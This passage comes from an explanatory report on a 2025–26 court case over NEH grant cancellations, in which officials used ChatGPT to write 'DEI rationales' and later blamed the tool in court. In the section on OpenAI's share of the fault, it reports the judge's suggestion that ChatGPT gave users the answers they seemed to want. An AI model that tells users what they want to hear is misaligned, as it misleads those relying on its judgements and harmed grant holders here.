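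Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight "why" a grant might relate to DEI. His wording suggests he was looking for a connection rather than checking whether there was one and being willing to accept a no. For many of these grants, ChatGPT was probably supplying reasons for a decision the officials would have made anyway, although nobody can now know which grants they would have spared.

### Who knew and who could have stopped it

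Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, who must first consult a council of 26 private citizens. The chair also decides whether a grant holder has failed to do what the money was for. The agency had hardly ever cancelled a grant. Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could recall only a couple of cancellations, where the grant holders had broken the terms.

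On 31 March 2025 Fox wrote to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". He added that he and Cavanaugh would "prefer that you remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald objected the next day. He wrote to Fox that where the spreadsheet's explanation showed a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". But in the same email he conceded, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent most of the cancellations on 2 April.

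Before most of the letters went out, McDonald emailed Fox and Cavanaugh, who were in charge, and told them what was wrong. They could have checked the warning against their own spreadsheet but decided not to. After that, grants lost because of absurd explanations were the result of their choice rather than an error.

DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. One of his directors had told a grant holder that "this was not an agency decision". McMahon concluded that McDonald's name was "simply a fig leaf", meant to make it appear that the official with the legal power to decide had done so.

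Nobody had told McDonald about ChatGPT, so he did not know that it had written the explanations he saw in a column headed "DEI Rationale." He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. The officials at first hid ChatGPT's role behind a person, the reverse of what happened in Southtown. The government pointed to ChatGPT only once it had to defend the cancellations in court.

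### The ChatGPT defence

The First Amendment does not require the government to pay for anyone's book or film. When the government pays people to deliver its own message, it can decide what that message is. But when it runs a programme to support other people's expression, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their point of view. McMahon found that the NEH ran this second kind of programme. Its grant holders own their work, and its terms require them to state that their opinions are not necessarily the agency's.

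The government replied that it does not have to subsidise every kind of speech. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop family-planning projects from using public money to promote abortion. McMahon answered that Congress had written that restriction into law, but had told the NEH to fund much of what DOGE was cancelling.

According to McMahon's summary, the government also suggested that there was no real constitutional problem because any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. It cited Fox's testimony that he had used the tool only to highlight how a grant might relate to DEI.

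McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, whose excuse was always "The devil made me do it". She held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, defined the criterion and adopted the answers. She added that courts punish lawyers who cite AI-invented cases in court papers, even though those lawyers could make the same excuse.

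Her answer is convincing, mainly because ChatGPT sorted the descriptions but people had decided that a grant related to DEI should lose its money. That rule would still have been theirs if ChatGPT had answered at random. The defence is also hard to reconcile with Fox's claim that the answers were only an "intermediary step", which would mean that he and Cavanaugh made the decisions themselves.

The defence resembles agency laundering, but it doesn't clearly meet all five conditions, because the officials had kept quiet about using the tool and so could hardly have vouched for it. McDonald's signature fits better, because it implied that the person whose job was to judge humanities projects had judged these, and it led grant holders to put their questions to someone who could not answer them.

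McMahon also based her equal protection ruling on the classifications. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she found that the officials had explicitly sorted grants by characteristics such as race, sex and religion, and that this sorting had no rational connection to any legitimate interest.

### Dividing the fault

The White House is responsible for the goal and the hurry. Giving agencies 30 days to review their grants made careless decisions more likely, and telling officials to follow the law helps little if they have no time to find out what it requires. But Trump's orders left the decisions to agency heads and gave DOGE only an advisory role. The orders do not explain why Fox and Cavanaugh overruled the chair or relied on answers they had not checked.

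Fox and Cavanaugh bear the most fault for how the grants were chosen. They could say that they were carrying out the president's policy and that somebody senior had given them a job they weren't trained for. The second point is fair, and it means the DOGE officials who recruited and supervised them share the blame. But Fox and Cavanaugh didn't need training to read McDonald's email, so their lack of it excuses them very little.

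McDonald is also at fault, though less so. He too wanted a fresh start, and he let DOGE use his name on cancellations he had called unjustified. McMahon described him as powerless, but she was deciding who had exercised the agency's legal authority, not whether he had behaved well. He could have refused to lend his name or alerted the council. DOGE might have gone ahead anyway, as Fox's message implied, but without the appearance of a lawful decision.

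OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant, and its share of the blame is probably small. ChatGPT had no obvious reason to refuse, because nothing in the prompt indicated that a yes could lead to someone losing a grant. A good model should still be able to distinguish an edition of Roman laws from a diversity programme. If McMahon's guess is correct and ChatGPT was giving its users the answers they seemed to want, that would be a fault in the model and OpenAI's share would be larger, but this would not reduce Fox and Cavanaugh's share.

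### The limits of the ruling

McMahon's ruling is one trial court's decision, and the government appealed it to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The scholarly societies have a separate appeal over claims that McMahon dismissed in 2025, according to the Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

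On appeal, the Second Circuit might never decide whether officials can blame ChatGPT. The government argues that a dispute over a cancelled grant is a contract dispute, and so belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court accepted versions of that argument in other grant cases. McMahon replied that those orders did not cover constitutional claims like these. If the Second Circuit disagrees with her, it could overturn her ruling on that ground alone.

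Few investigators will have such good evidence. The government first gave the court 27 documents, which contained nothing about keyword searches or AI. McMahon ordered it to search properly, and it produced about 3,700 more. With only the first set and the letters, an investigator would probably have concluded that McDonald had reviewed the grants and cancelled them himself.

The ruling also depends on what the officials were trying to do, so it is a poor guide to cases where a system departs from its instructions. If Fox had asked ChatGPT to find grant holders who had not filed their financial reports, and it had wrongly listed the makers of *My Underground Mother*, the government would still have to answer for cancelling their grant. But the mistake would not show that the government disliked their point of view, and a First Amendment claim would probably fail. An investigator would then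 have to ask how carefully Fox had tested the system and what he did when the film-makers sent in their receipts.

### What happened to the grants

In July 2025 McMahon suspended the cancellations and barred the government from giving the money to anyone else while the case continued. In May 2026 she ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations permanently. She did not order it to pay the grants, because she accepted that a claim for payment might have to go to the Court of Federal Claims.

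The agency is restoring them anyway, to comply with her ruling. NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published in June, gave grant holders until 30 November to apply without asking for an extension. NEH warned that processing might take several months because it had many grants to restore and few staff. Grant holders get extra time to finish their projects and can claim for eligible work they did in the meantime, but they get no more money. NEH's *Award Reinstatement Instructions* exclude people whose grants were still pending or on offer in April 2025.

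Restoring a grant does not undo all the harm of losing it. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor who was writing about the theft of antiquities from a temple, says the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. Lee Jasperse turned down other work, then lost a fellowship that depended on $30,000 from the agency. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so neither man has to pay for these losses himself.
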